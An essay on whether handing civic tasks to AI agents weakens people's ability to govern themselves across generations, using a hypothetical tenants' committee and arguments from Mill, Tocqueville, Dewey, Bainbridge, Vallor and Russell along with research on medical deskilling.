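# How people learn to govern themselves, and what happens to that learning when machines take over the tasks

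## The question, the terms and the argument in five steps

Self-government means that the members of a group make the decisions that bind them all and answer to one another for the results. It includes national elections, juries, union branches, school boards and the committee of a block of flats. This work takes skill, and an old line of political thought holds that people learn most of it by doing the work alongside others who have done it before. John Stuart Mill's warning about the good despot who leaves his people nothing to do belongs to this tradition.

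AI systems can now do some of that work. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task of many steps, such as collecting quotations and placing an order, with little or no supervision. If people hand civic tasks to agents, the agents may do them faster and perhaps better. The open question is whether the people who would have learned from doing those tasks, and others who would later have learned from those people, end up less able to govern themselves. No generation has yet grown up with such agents, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from philosophy, mathematical models, research on civic life before AI, and fields such as medicine where people already rely on machines.

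### The terms

Civic competence means the skills and knowledge that people need to take part in collective decisions: weighing evidence, giving reasons, listening, organising, and holding officials to account. A parent uses it when she reads a school's accounts, notices that the heating bill has doubled and gets the head teacher to explain why. Civic responsibility is a disposition to treat common affairs as one's own business and to answer to others for one's part in them. A neighbour shows it by reporting a broken street lamp when everyone else assumes that someone already has. A person can have plenty of civic responsibility with very little civic competence.

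Practice here means repeatedly doing a task with real consequences. A lay magistrate who hears case after case is practising, a pupil in a lesson on the courts is not, and a mock trial falls in between. Transmission is the passing of skills and dispositions from people who have them to newcomers, through family, school, work or shared activity, as when a shop steward takes a new colleague along to a pay negotiation. Part of what the steward passes on is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down and people learn mostly by working beside someone who has it. An example is being able to tell whether an employer who promises to "look into it" means no.

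Delegation means letting another person, body or machine do a task or make a decision on one's behalf. A village delegates when it pays a firm to run its hall, and a voter delegates when he copies a chatbot's list of candidates onto the ballot. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use a narrower definition for AI. They count a case as delegation only when someone adopts an AI recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than they would otherwise have given it. By that definition, a voter who asks the chatbot how a councillor voted on the bypass is only consulting it. They concede that most existing studies record what people intend or report, and so do not establish that delegation in this narrower sense is widespread.

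In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, proposed a distinction between complementary and competitive tools. A complementary tool leaves users' ability intact when it is taken away, and often greater than before. Expert abacus users, for example, end up working from a mental abacus and can put the wooden one aside. When we lose a competitive tool, such as a calculator or satellite navigation, "we are no better than when we started", in Krakauer's words. His wording is loose, as the philosopher John Danaher complained in a piece for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. Danaher looks at whether users can rebuild the procedure in their own heads. Abacus users can see and feel the steps of a calculation, which a calculator hides. In civic life, a budget sheet that makes the treasurer fill in each line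 is probably complementary, since after a few years she could draw up the budget without it. A program that returns a finished budget is probably competitive, though a treasurer who took that budget apart every year might learn a good deal from it.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. A chairwoman is deskilled if she loses control of a contested meeting because she has not run one for ten years. Never-skilling happens when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because they no longer have occasions to learn it. The chairwoman's successor, who has only chaired meetings that approved machine-prepared papers without debate, may never learn to run a contested one.

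The terms "deskilling" and "never-skilling" come from medicine. HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) reproduces a passage from The Lancet in which Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol use both terms alongside "mis-skilling", the adoption of errors or bias from AI. *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes the first two by timing. Deskilling happens to experienced clinicians through long reliance on AI, while never-skilling happens during training, when AI does too much of the reasoning that a student should be learning to do. So far, never-skilling is more a hypothesis about trainees than a finding. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat, a deputy editor at The Lancet, writes only that it could happen and calls it a cautious concern.

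"Deskilling" has another sense that can cause confusion. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, define it first as a reduction in the skill that a task requires, and then as the erosion of a clinician's own reasoning. These can come apart. A vote-counting machine lowers the skill that a count requires on the day a town installs it, but the tellers lose their own skill only later, and only if they stop counting by hand. The loss in the person is what matters here. (Philosophers extend the word to ethical judgement and speak of moral deskilling.)

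The distinction matters because the two losses affect the next generation differently. An adult who gets rusty takes the loss with her when she leaves, and her rustiness doesn't stop a younger person from learning the same skill elsewhere. It affects the next generation only if newcomers were going to learn from her, because she now has less to show them. Never-skilling affects the next generation directly, and then the one after it, since people who never learned will one day be the only teachers available. *Flight rules for clinical AI* makes the similar point that young doctors who train with AI already around them have little skill to lose yet, so the more basic worry is that they never acquire it.

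*AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling a retrospective harm and the easiest of the three to treat, at least in principle, because a hospital can reinstate the practice it displaced. It also calls deskilling the most visible of the three, since a person who used to pass an assessment now does worse on it. Natali (2025) is much less confident, describing deskilling in healthcare as gradual, often imperceptible and hard to measure, with tacit knowledge among the things it affects most. Natali's caution seems the better guide for civic skills, because hospitals record how well their doctors perform, but hardly anyone measures how well a committee listens. Never-skilling is even harder to detect, because a newcomer has no earlier performance to compare with and an observer has to compare her with somebody else.

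### A tenants' association

An imaginary association of sixty flats has a committee of six, who serve for three years. Two leave and two join at every annual meeting. Each autumn the committee walks round the building, collects quotations, argues over whether to repair the lift or the roof first, and defends the repairs budget to the other tenants. Newcomers mostly watch in their first autumn. By their third, they know that a certain plumber's estimates always rise, and that the one tenant who complains about damp has five neighbours with the same complaint who keep quiet.

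Now the association hands the job to an AI agent. The agent reads the repair log, requests quotes, ranks the repairs and posts a budget, which the committee approves in ten minutes.

The old members stop ringing contractors, arguing with each other and standing up to justify the result. If the agent failed next year, they could take over again, if reluctantly. If it failed in five years, they might do the job badly. The new members never see a quarrel about the lift get settled, and nobody talks them out of their first bad idea. Two experienced members leave at each annual meeting, so the number on the committee who have ever set a budget falls from six at the handover to four after the first meeting, two after the second and none after the third. Former members may still live in the building and remember how to do it, but later members have little reason to ask them. Later members don't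 question why the lift came before the roof, because they have only ever been given a finished budget.

Delegating also has benefits. If the old routine took each member thirty hours a year, delegating saves the tenants 180 hours. The budget may improve, since an agent can compare a dozen quotations where volunteers compared three, and no member can quietly put his own staircase first. A night-shift nurse who could not spare thirty hours can now sit on the committee. An association whose committee collapsed years ago for want of volunteers has no practice to lose by delegating. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that whether delegation helps or harms depends on the baseline, on who delegates and under what institutions.

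Tenants could always have hired a property manager, and it seems they would have lost the same practice, so the argument applies to delegation in general and not only to AI. But tenants can question a manager at the annual meeting and sue him if he cheats, whereas delegation to a language model, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe it, may leave them no one to hold to account. An AI agent may also be cheap enough to take over jobs for which nobody would have hired a manager.

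The handover is also a matter of degree. A committee that asks the agent for quotations and then argues as before has kept most of its practice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest ways to measure when consultation becomes delegation, including how much time people spend on the options and how willing they are to justify the decision in their own words. The tenants can check whether anyone on the committee can explain to the meeting, without reading from the screen, why the roof has to wait.

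Agents of late 2026 could do a good part of this job, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a testing organisation, found models weaker where a task needs judgement. Of 1,754 business and government leaders surveyed for EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 83% reported using agents for lower-risk internal tasks and 41% letting them make or approve material business decisions. PYMNTS, which surveyed large American companies in November, found that 89% used agents but only 20% were willing to let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The two surveys used different questions and samples,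 which may explain much of the gap, and neither covered volunteers dealing with a problem such as a leaking roof.

### The five steps

The argument that delegation weakens later self-government needs five claims.

1. *People acquire civic competence largely by practice.* "Largely" leaves room for lessons and books. To test the claim, a researcher would give some people real civic tasks, give others instruction or nothing, and compare what they can do afterwards.
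2. *Newcomers acquire it beside people who already have it.* If solitary practice worked just as well, the rotation on the tenants' committee would not matter. Studies that follow families and associations over many years bear on this, as do experiments that seat novices with or without an experienced partner.
3. *Delegation removes those occasions.* This fails wherever a committee goes on arguing over the agent's draft line by line. The best evidence would come from watching groups and professions that have already delegated, and from experiments that measure how much effort people still make when a machine helps.
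4. *Nothing else replaces them.* The tenants might spend their 180 hours fighting the landlord over the heating, which is practice of a more demanding kind. Schools might do more, or the agent might work as a tutor. One good substitute within most people's reach would refute the claim, but to confirm it researchers would have to look for substitutes over decades and fail to find them. Historical studies of places that lost their associations come closest.
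5. *Self-government needs people to have the competence even when the machines perform well.* Part of this is a question about what self-government is and why anyone should value it, and only philosophical argument can address that. Another part is practical. Whether people who have never set a budget can spot a bad one is something an experiment can test.

The conclusion needs all five claims to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance. That estimate is too crude to rely on, because the claims are surely related and each can be partly true. For example, if practice supplies half of civic competence and other activities replace half of the lost practice, the tenants' successors are still worse off, and the dispute is over how much. Even so, strong evidence for one step does not make up for weakness in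 another.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to do a task or not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the task. Experiments are usually short and limited to a narrow setting. One could show, for example, that tenants who drafted a budget with AI help understood it less a week later than those who drafted one without it. But an experiment can hardly run for thirty years, and it provides little evidence about what happens once every association in a city delegates to AI and the experienced people have gone.

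What we measure matters as much as the design. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that performance with assistance is not a reliable sign of what a person has learned, partly because the effort that slows people down can also make learning last. A better repairs budget is therefore not reliable evidence that the committee has learned anything. To find out, someone has to switch the agent off and see what the members can do without it.

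In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions over several years. This can show that members grew more confident after they joined a committee, which a single survey cannot. But people choose to join committees, and those who join may already have been changing for other reasons, such as a new child or a quarrel with the landlord. Statistical controls remove the effects of causes that researchers thought to measure, and comparing each person with their earlier self also removes the effects of fixed traits.

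Comparisons of different people before and after a change provide weaker evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known example. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI help and in 22.4% afterwards. Critics pointed out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study covered only nineteen doctors. The fall is consistent with deskilling but does not establish it.

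A case study examines one association, town or workplace in depth. It is the best way to see how tacit knowledge passes, or fails to pass, from one person to another. A single well-documented case can also prove that something is possible. But one case cannot show how common it is, and researchers tend to pick cases because something striking happened there.

A formal model is a set of assumptions written as equations, from which consequences can be derived. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers whose firm can leave a task to AI. In each period, a worker closes at most a share φπ(1 − π) of the gap between their skill and a benchmark, where π is the probability that the AI works and φ is a rate of learning. The product π(1 − π) peaks at 0.25, when the AI works half the time. At 99% reliability it is about 0.01, so the worker learns about twenty-five times more slowly than at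 the peak. This result would be alarming for the tenants if their agent were very good, but it depends on the assumption that workers need both the AI's successes to learn from and its failures to practise on. The paper also considers alternatives, including one in which some learning does not depend on failures. Under that assumption, a near-perfect AI need not bring learning almost to a stop. The model does not establish which assumption fits a committee of tenants.

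## Arguments that self-government is learned by doing it

Long before anyone tested the idea experimentally, philosophers claimed that people learn to be citizens through practice. They argued from crafts, history and their own travels, which is too little evidence to show how large the effect is. Their texts are more useful for their explanations of how practice might teach, which are detailed enough to check, and for the question of whether a people would lose anything by handing its affairs to someone who manages them better.

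### Learning by acting

In *Moral Virtue*, the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares becoming good to learning a craft. People become builders by building and harpists by playing the harp, and they become just by doing just things. He scorns those who study theories of goodness instead, likening them to patients who listen closely to the doctor and then ignore every instruction.

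Aristotle writes that moral excellence comes from habit, but that intellectual excellence comes mainly from instruction. Taken strictly, this makes practice the source of civic responsibility, which is a disposition, and leaves much of civic competence to teachers. But chairing a quarrelsome meeting seems closer to playing the harp, which he says people learn by playing, than to learning geometry, so practice probably teaches a good share of civic competence too.

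Aristotle also sets conditions on the acts themselves. A man who writes a correct sentence because somebody prompted him is not yet a grammarian. A just act shows a just character only if the person knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled disposition. A committee member who reads out a fair decision that somebody else prepared has done a fair thing, but by this standard she has had little practice at being fair. (Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, applies similar reasoning to machines.)

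Tocqueville, a French visitor to the United States, thought he had watched ordinary people learn this way. In *Trial by Jury in the United States Considered as a Political Institution*, a passage from *Democracy in America* (1835), he described the jury as a free school that is always open. In his account, jurors come to understand the law by hearing lawyers argue, taking advice from a judge and watching two neighbours fight over something that matters to them. They also pick up some of the judge's habits of mind, so they learn from an expert as well as by doing. Tocqueville valued civil juries more than criminal ones because few people expect to be prosecuted but anyone might face a lawsuit, and jurors who know this judge others as they would want to be judged.

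The evidence for these claims is one observer's impression. Tocqueville credited Americans' political good sense mainly to their long use of civil juries, but they also had town meetings, newspapers and many clubs, and he had no way to separate the effects. He wrote that he did not know whether juries help the people in the dispute, only that they help the jurors.

Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, also described how New England towns shared out their work. A town of two or three thousand people, including the women and children who could not hold office, had nineteen principal offices. The town fined anyone who refused to serve, and paid for most of the work so that poorer men could afford to do it. When the town needed a school, its elected officials had to call the voters together, explain the need, estimate the cost and suggest a site. The voters then decided. Tocqueville thought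 this work taught people to govern themselves because the town had real power. Without that power, he wrote, a town could have good subjects but no active citizens.

He added that the more advanced a society is, the less patience it has with the blunders of self-governing towns, and the more likely it is to give up on them before they have learned. Learners' mistakes look even worse when a machine can do the same job without making them.

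Tocqueville's other example was associations. Members of a political association learn to keep order in a crowd and to give way to a common plan, and they can learn this without risking their money. Tocqueville feared that if government did what associations used to do, people would lose the idea of joining together and then need government more. This is an early version of the claim that delegation leads to more delegation, and he offered little evidence for it. He observed that civil associations are rare where the law forbids political ones, but the ban would explain that even if people had not lost the habit of associating. The Nordic countries have very large public sectors and also high membership of associations, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of his claim.

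### Why each generation starts again

In *Education as a Necessity of Life*, the opening chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey imagines a plague that ends a society by killing all its members at once. Every member will die anyway, but the society survives only because they die at different times, which lets older members pass on what they know to people born without that knowledge.

Dewey admitted that this is close to a truism. It shows that some transmission has to happen, but not how. He thought schools were a fairly superficial means, and that people learn most from living and working with others. Children in simple societies pick up adult customs by joining in adult work, whereas lessons easily become remote from anything the pupil cares about. He worried that schooling alone would make people sharp and informed but leave them without a social disposition. In present terms,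 they would have some civic competence without civic responsibility.

Two of his concessions complicate the case for practice. He says that children find it harder to join in adult work as it becomes more complicated, and that a complex society cannot pass on everything it knows without schools. A defender of delegation can therefore cite him in favour of teaching more civics. He also says that shared activity stops educating people once it becomes routine. A committee that has approved much the same budget with little scrutiny for ten years may be teaching its newcomers nothing, with or without a machine.

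Carole Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) applied the argument to the workplace. Drawing on Rousseau, Mill and the socialist G. D. H. Cole, she argued that adults spend so much of their lives at work that a job spent taking orders trains them to take orders, and that an occasional vote cannot undo that. If she is right, people who share in decisions at work should come to feel that they can affect events and carry that confidence into politics. A factory experiment has since tested this prediction.

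Pateman also graded participation by power. In pseudo-participation, managers have already made a decision and consult workers to win their acceptance. In partial participation, workers influence a decision that managers still control. In full participation, every member of the group has equal power over the outcome. The scale is useful, but it doesn't measure whether people use the power they have. Members of the tenants' committee that approves an AI agent's budget in ten minutes still have full power on paper, but they have stopped using it.

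### The good despot

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), starts from a common saying of his time, that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. He grants almost everything the saying needs. Laws are good, judges are fair, taxes are light and the best people hold every post. He remarks that a ruler who achieved this would have to see everything and supervise every district in a day of twenty-four hours, and then sets even that difficulty aside. What remains is one person of superhuman ability managing everybody else's affairs. Mill then asks what sort of people the others would become. His answer, with some steps from later in the same chapter, runs roughly like this:

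1. The despot looks after all the common interests of the people and does all the thinking that those interests require.
2. So nothing that ordinary subjects think about public affairs has any effect, unless the despot happens to listen.
3. Almost everyone needs the prospect of some practical use before they will think hard about a subject or train for a job.
4. Caring depends on acting, so people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it.
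5. Private life does not make up the difference, because most work is routine and serves only the worker's own needs.
6. So the subjects become ignorant of public affairs and indifferent to them.
7. The improvement of the people themselves is the chief element of good government.
8. So a despot who does everything else well still does not provide good government.

Mill's argument doesn't depend on the despot making a mistake, which is why it has lasted longer than the monarchies he had in mind. A critic has to reject either its claim about human motivation or its claim about what government is for.

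Most of the argument about motivation depends on the claim that people need some prospect of using their thinking before they will do it. Mill allows that scholars, officials and people running a business will keep some ability within a narrow range, but he expects the rest to know public affairs the way people know a trade whose tools they have never handled. The claim is shaky as a generalisation about people, since plenty of them learn Latin or memorise cricket scores for no purpose. It is more believable about dull subjects, such as the contents of a repair log, which few tenants would read for pleasure.

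Mill considers whether a despot could simply educate his subjects, and replies that any real education makes people want to run their own affairs. He cites the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, whose teachers were Jesuits. I think this reply weakens his case a little.

If lessons alone can make people want self-government when they have never practised it, then people without power need not become passive.

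Mill also considers a despot who tolerates a free press and lets towns run themselves. He agrees that political ability would then grow. But sooner or later public opinion would turn against the ruler, who would have to suppress it or give way and become a constitutional king. Until then the citizens would enjoy their freedom only by his permission.

The other half of the chapter describes what public duties teach. Mill argues that a private citizen serving on a jury or in a parish office has to weigh other people's interests and, when claims conflict, follow some rule other than his own preference. He usually does this beside more experienced people who supply him with reasons. Mill believed that this made English jurors and parish officers very different from men who had only copied documents or served behind a counter. He thought the effect was far greater in ancient Athens, where citizens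 sat on large juries and in the assembly, and he cited the quality of the speeches that orators addressed to them as proof. The evidence for both claims is weak, because the surviving speeches are the ones that later readers thought worth copying, and the men who became parish officers may have differed from the clerks before they took office. The chapter also relies on stereotypes about "Orientals" and southern Europeans, which deserve no weight.

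Mill's second, more practical complaint is that good government of this kind does not last. He argues that a people that loses the habit of freedom declines within a few generations. His example is Rome, where the mild rule of Augustus left nobody with the spirit to resist Tiberius, who was worse. The timescale suits a question about later generations, but the example is weak. Roman self-government had broken down in civil war before Augustus took over, so the loss of civic ability may have led to despotism rather than resulted from it.

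Mill's subjects also commit a crime if they disobey, whereas a tenants' association can vote to take its budget back. Tocqueville had already described a case closer to voluntary delegation. He imagined an elected power that behaves like a parent who does not want the children to grow up. It secures people's pleasures, runs their main concerns and would gladly spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". They accept it because they chose it. He feared for freedom in small matters more than in great ones, because small matters come up every day and people who keep giving way lose the habit of deciding anything.

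### A means to good government, or part of a good life

Writers in this tradition often don't distinguish between two claims. The first is that practice improves government, because people who have governed themselves will do it better later, or will at least notice when a ruler governs badly. The second is that governing oneself is part of a good life, whatever the results.

Two imaginary cases show how the claims differ. In the first, the good despot never dies and never makes a mistake. If practice is only a means to good government, his subjects' incompetence hardly matters, but if self-government is part of a good life, they have still lost something. In the second, a town runs its own affairs for a century, does it badly and learns nothing. Practice has failed as a means, but the townspeople have still had whatever good there is in governing themselves.

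An experiment could refute the claim that self-government is a means to better judgement, by showing that practice does not improve anyone's judgement, but no experiment could refute the claim that self-government is part of a good life. If citizens could get the same skills from a course or a strategy game, someone who cares only about skills should be satisfied, but someone who values governing oneself would not be, because neither activity is governing.

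Mill came closer to valuing self-government as a means than his reputation suggests. He judged a constitution by how well it manages affairs with the abilities people already have, and by what it does to those abilities. Elsewhere he defended despotism over peoples he considered backward, provided that it improved them. That would be odd if he valued self-rule apart from its effects. The effects he cared about included better people as well as better laws. His phrase "the improvement of the people themselves" covers both, which may be why some readers think he valued self-government as a means and others think he valued it for its own sake.

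If practice is a means, step 5 of the argument (that people need competence even when the machines perform well) is an argument for keeping that competence as insurance against failure. If a ruler or a machine has a 1% chance of failing badly in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in thirty years is about 26%. By then, few of the people who remember how to do the job will still be around. Whether the insurance is worthwhile depends on the probability of failure and on how quickly people could relearn the job.

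The argument also depends on how many people need the skill, because a small trained reserve might be enough. Mill gives a reason to doubt it. He thought that most members of the Parliament of his day meant well by working men, but that hardly any looked at a strike as a striker would. Even people who mean well overlook those who have no voice. This counts against leaving government to a few experts, though not against the despot Mill imagines, who sees everything by assumption.

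The claim about the good life faces a simpler difficulty, which is that many people live well without ever sitting on a committee, and some would much rather not. It seems easier to defend a weaker version, that people should have the final say over the rules that bind them, even if they seldom use it. On that version, the tenants lose nothing by delegating as long as they can take the work back. But a right to take over is worth little if nobody knows how to do the job, so even this version requires the tenants to have some competence.

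### Leaving it to leaders

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that citizens need little practice because they have little to do. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he defined democracy as a method in which leaders win the power to decide by competing for votes. In his view, voters choose leaders and can later dismiss them, but should not interfere in between. He held that a typical citizen reasons much worse about politics than about his own business, largely because he bears no responsibility for the outcome when his opinion on a matter like foreign policy has no effect.

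That diagnosis is very close to Mill's premise that people think hard only when they expect some use for the result. But Mill concludes that people should be given more responsibility, beginning with small public jobs where they can see the results, while Schumpeter would ask less of them. Schumpeter saw little encouragement in local affairs, since he knew of men who were scrupulous at the office but indifferent to bad practice in the town hall. Those men held no post in local government, however, and Mill's prediction is about people who do.

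The best reply comes from Tocqueville, who found it hard to see how people who had wholly given up the habit of governing themselves could choose their governors well. A follower of Schumpeter can answer that removing a bad leader takes much less skill than leading, which is surely right as far as it goes. Tenants can see water coming through the ceiling and vote out whoever is responsible, but it is harder for them to see that the committee bought a cheap repair that will fail in eight years. Schumpeter himself said that one of the conditions for democracy to work is an electorate good enough to resist crooks and cranks. So he too needs voters with some civic competence, and he must explain where they get it. His argument reduces the competence that step 5 requires, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

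### Practice that makes people worse

The philosopher Jason Brennan agrees that taking part in politics changes people, but he argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that it often makes them reason worse. He sorts citizens into "hobbits", who know and care little about politics, "hooligans", who follow it like sports fans, and "vulcans", who weigh evidence calmly. Mill hoped participation would turn hobbits into something like vulcans, but Brennan thinks it mostly produces hooligans. He relies partly on research by the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that people who often hear opposing views tend to participate less in politics, while activists mix more with people who agree with them.

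Brennan's findings are consistent with Aristotle's remark that playing the harp produces bad harpists as well as good ones, which is why learners need teachers. It therefore matters what Brennan's activists have been practising. A canvasser practises winning and does not have to weigh the other side's interests. A juror, by contrast, has to reach a verdict with strangers she did not choose, and a housing committee has one budget to spend and its members have to live in the building afterwards. Brennan's evidence is mostly about elections and partisan talk, whereas Mill's account is about learning by holding a public post. Some of the evidence is also only correlational, so politics may attract people who already think like fans.

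Brennan can answer that small groups go wrong too, when a loud member dominates or members talk each other into more extreme views. How often that happens is an empirical question. But even if the reply to him succeeds, Brennan gives good reason to drop Mill's claim that any participation is useful, even in the smallest public function. Step 1 is more defensible as a claim about one kind of practice, in which people who disagree share a decision and answer for the result. It would follow that citizens might lose very little useful training if a machine took over canvassing.

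### Learning as a by-product

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, argues that a tradition he traces from Mill to Pateman is self-defeating because it treats politics as an end in itself. His objection depends on the idea of states that are essentially by-products, the subject of a chapter in his *Sour Grapes* (1983). People can reach such states only while aiming at something else. Sleep and spontaneity are examples, since trying hard to achieve either prevents it. Elster puts civic education in the same group. Jurors learn because they are trying to reach the right verdict. If they believed that the trial existed for their own improvement, they would have no reason to take the evidence seriously and would not improve.

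This seems to be a problem for Tocqueville's indifference to the people in the dispute, because a juror who shared it might not learn much. It weakens Mill's argument less, because he also expected popular government to manage affairs better. It most damages the view that an institution should be kept only for what it teaches.

*On behalf of "the participation of the people"* (De-Shalit, 1997) reports a good reply by Joseph Chan and David Miller, that a by-product can be a reason for choosing one institution over another even though it cannot be the motive of the people who take part. A legislator may keep juries partly because they educate, while the jurors think only about the case. The legislator doesn't have to hide this reason, since jurors who know that the work educates them still have a defendant to judge. Dewey similarly wrote that institutions begin with practical aims, and that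 people only gradually notice the educational by-product and let it influence how they run them.

The reply works as long as there is a real case to decide. Suppose an AI agent sets the tenants' budget, and each autumn the committee draws up its own for practice and files it away. Elster's objection and Mill's premise about use both imply that this exercise will decay, because members will not argue for long over a lift repair that the agent has already arranged.

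Yet people do train successfully with nothing at stake, as fire crews do in drills and pianists do when they play scales. So the objection cannot hold in its strongest form, at least for skills. But fire crews expect a real fire. Mill says only that people will not qualify themselves for functions they have no chance of exercising, so his argument allows for drills where that chance is real. A practice budget might keep its value if the committee took over the real one at unpredictable intervals. It would still teach competence better than responsibility, because members would not have to answer to anyone for a budget that has no effect.

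The association could instead let the committee's budget stand even though the agent's would be better. Then the consequences are real, but the members need some reason for doing the work besides their own education. They have no such reason to compare quotations, and the other tenants might reasonably object to paying for the mistakes. Deciding whether the top floor's roof comes before the lift that two elderly tenants rely on is different, because it involves what the neighbours owe one another. They have a reason to settle that themselves however good the agent is. So Elster's point supports keeping people in charge of conflicts of interest and leaving the calculations to the machine. But newcomers may learn to judge such conflicts partly through the dull work, as the old committee did when it walked round the building and found five tenants who had kept quiet about the damp.

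## Arguments about handing judgement to capable machines

No machine yet matches Mill's good despot, who never makes a mistake. Early writers on automation considered machines that usually work but sometimes fail, and the people who must step in when they do. Some recent writers leave failures out of their arguments, because an argument that depends on them gets weaker as machines improve.

### Taking over from a machine

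Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are slow and unreliable. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that those same operators are then left with the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

An operator who has not run the process by hand for years finds it harder to take over because he is out of practice, and he usually has to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Monitoring the machine is also hard. Studies of vigilance found that even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log may not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot easily check the machine's decisions one by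 one, because the company installed it to make better decisions than he does. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, which is roughly what the tenants' committee does when it approves the agent's budget in ten minutes.

Bainbridge also saw a problem for later generations of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they have skills that their successors can't be expected to have. She thought operators gain a working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. People taught the theory in a classroom without practice will probably not understand or remember much of it. Macroresilience's blog post *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) extends the worry to teachers. An experienced teacher can probably get good results from a largely automated classroom, but her successor may never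 have run an ordinary one.

This provides a mechanism for step 3 (delegation removes the occasions for learning) and counts against classroom teaching as a substitute under step 4. The claim about generations would be wrong if operators who had never run a plant by hand handled its failures as well as those who had. Good simulators might make that possible. Bainbridge recommended them where a short period of manual control in each shift was not possible, and she noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

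Committees usually have more time than plant operators to respond when a machine fails. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time, and if the tenants' agent breaks down in September, the committee has weeks to ask around. Her argument therefore applies best to civic emergencies, such as a burst water main, and to knowledge that takes more than a few weeks to acquire, such as which neighbours keep quiet about the damp.

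One reply is that people can put the effort they save into higher skills. A study that Bainbridge cites gives this some support. Pilots reported more planning under autopilot when their own aircraft had an emergency, apparently because they no longer had to fly by hand and could think about other things. But they reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions for them. The pilots also already knew how to fly, whereas newcomers usually start with the easy parts of a job. Bainbridge warned that automation can make the difficult parts harder by taking the easy parts away.

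### Moral skill

In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea of deskilling to ethics. She starts from Aristotle's claim that people become good by practice. Moral skills, such as noticing who will suffer from a decision, need repeated use in real situations, and new technologies can remove some of those situations. Practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular case calls for, depends on these skills, so people who lose chances to practise them may become less wise. Vallor's examples included automated weapons and social robots. A soldier who never has to decide whether to fire gets no practice in restraint, and a son whose mother has a robot carer may get less practice in patience.

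Vallor thought the loss was avoidable. She held that the same technologies could improve moral skill, but that market and cultural pressures were not pushing them in that direction.

How much people lose by handing judgement to machines depends largely on whether moral skill carries over from one part of life to another. A woman who learned fairness by settling her children's quarrels may be able to apply it on a tenants' committee, and then she would lose little if a machine took over the committee's arguments. But if fairness between neighbours is a separate skill, she has to learn it on the committee or somewhere very like it. A researcher could compare people with similar family and working lives, some with civic experience and some without. If both groups judged civic disputes equally well, that would be strong evidence against Vallor's worry as it applies here. For now the argument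 is plausible but hard to test, because people disagree about which answers are right, which makes the judgements difficult to score.

Vallor's argument also raises a problem for a popular remedy. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people with good character and well-developed judgement can responsibly use systems they do not fully understand, provided they know enough about how the systems behave. Their main example is the military. This remedy depends on people having good judgement, but if Vallor is right, the systems may be taking away the practice they need to develop it.

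### Why people bother to learn

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is more worried about motivation. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he warned of "enfeeblement", in which people hand so much to machines that they lose their own abilities. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he argued that every generation has to learn to be competent from scratch, and that people have spent about a trillion person-years doing so (equal to ten years each for a hundred billion people). They did it, he argued, because society would stop functioning otherwise. Schools and prizes also reward learning, but he thinks they do so mostly because learning has been useful. Once machines do the useful work, he expects the whole culture of learning to decay quickly unless people act to prevent it.

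The trillion years measure how much effort civilisation has needed so far, not how much of it people would drop if they could. Mill's argument about motivation had a similar gap. But Russell's version covers more than Mill's, because the machines could take over teaching as well as governing. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists running elections and teaching children to read among the jobs that general-purpose AI could do. Schools are supposed to be one of the substitutes for lost practice under step 4, but Russell's argument implies that pupils might have less reason to use them.

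Chess is a partial counterexample. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people still spend years learning the game. But tournaments forbid players to consult a computer, so human skill is still useful there. A society could similarly reserve some decisions for people, though Elster's objection suggests that they might not try very hard if everyone knew a better answer was available.

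Better evidence might come from people who already have little practical need to learn, such as heirs to large fortunes. If they take up demanding subjects about as often as other people with similar schooling, Russell is probably too pessimistic. But heirs live among people who need to learn and who admire those who have learned, so that result would not show what happens when nobody needs to learn.

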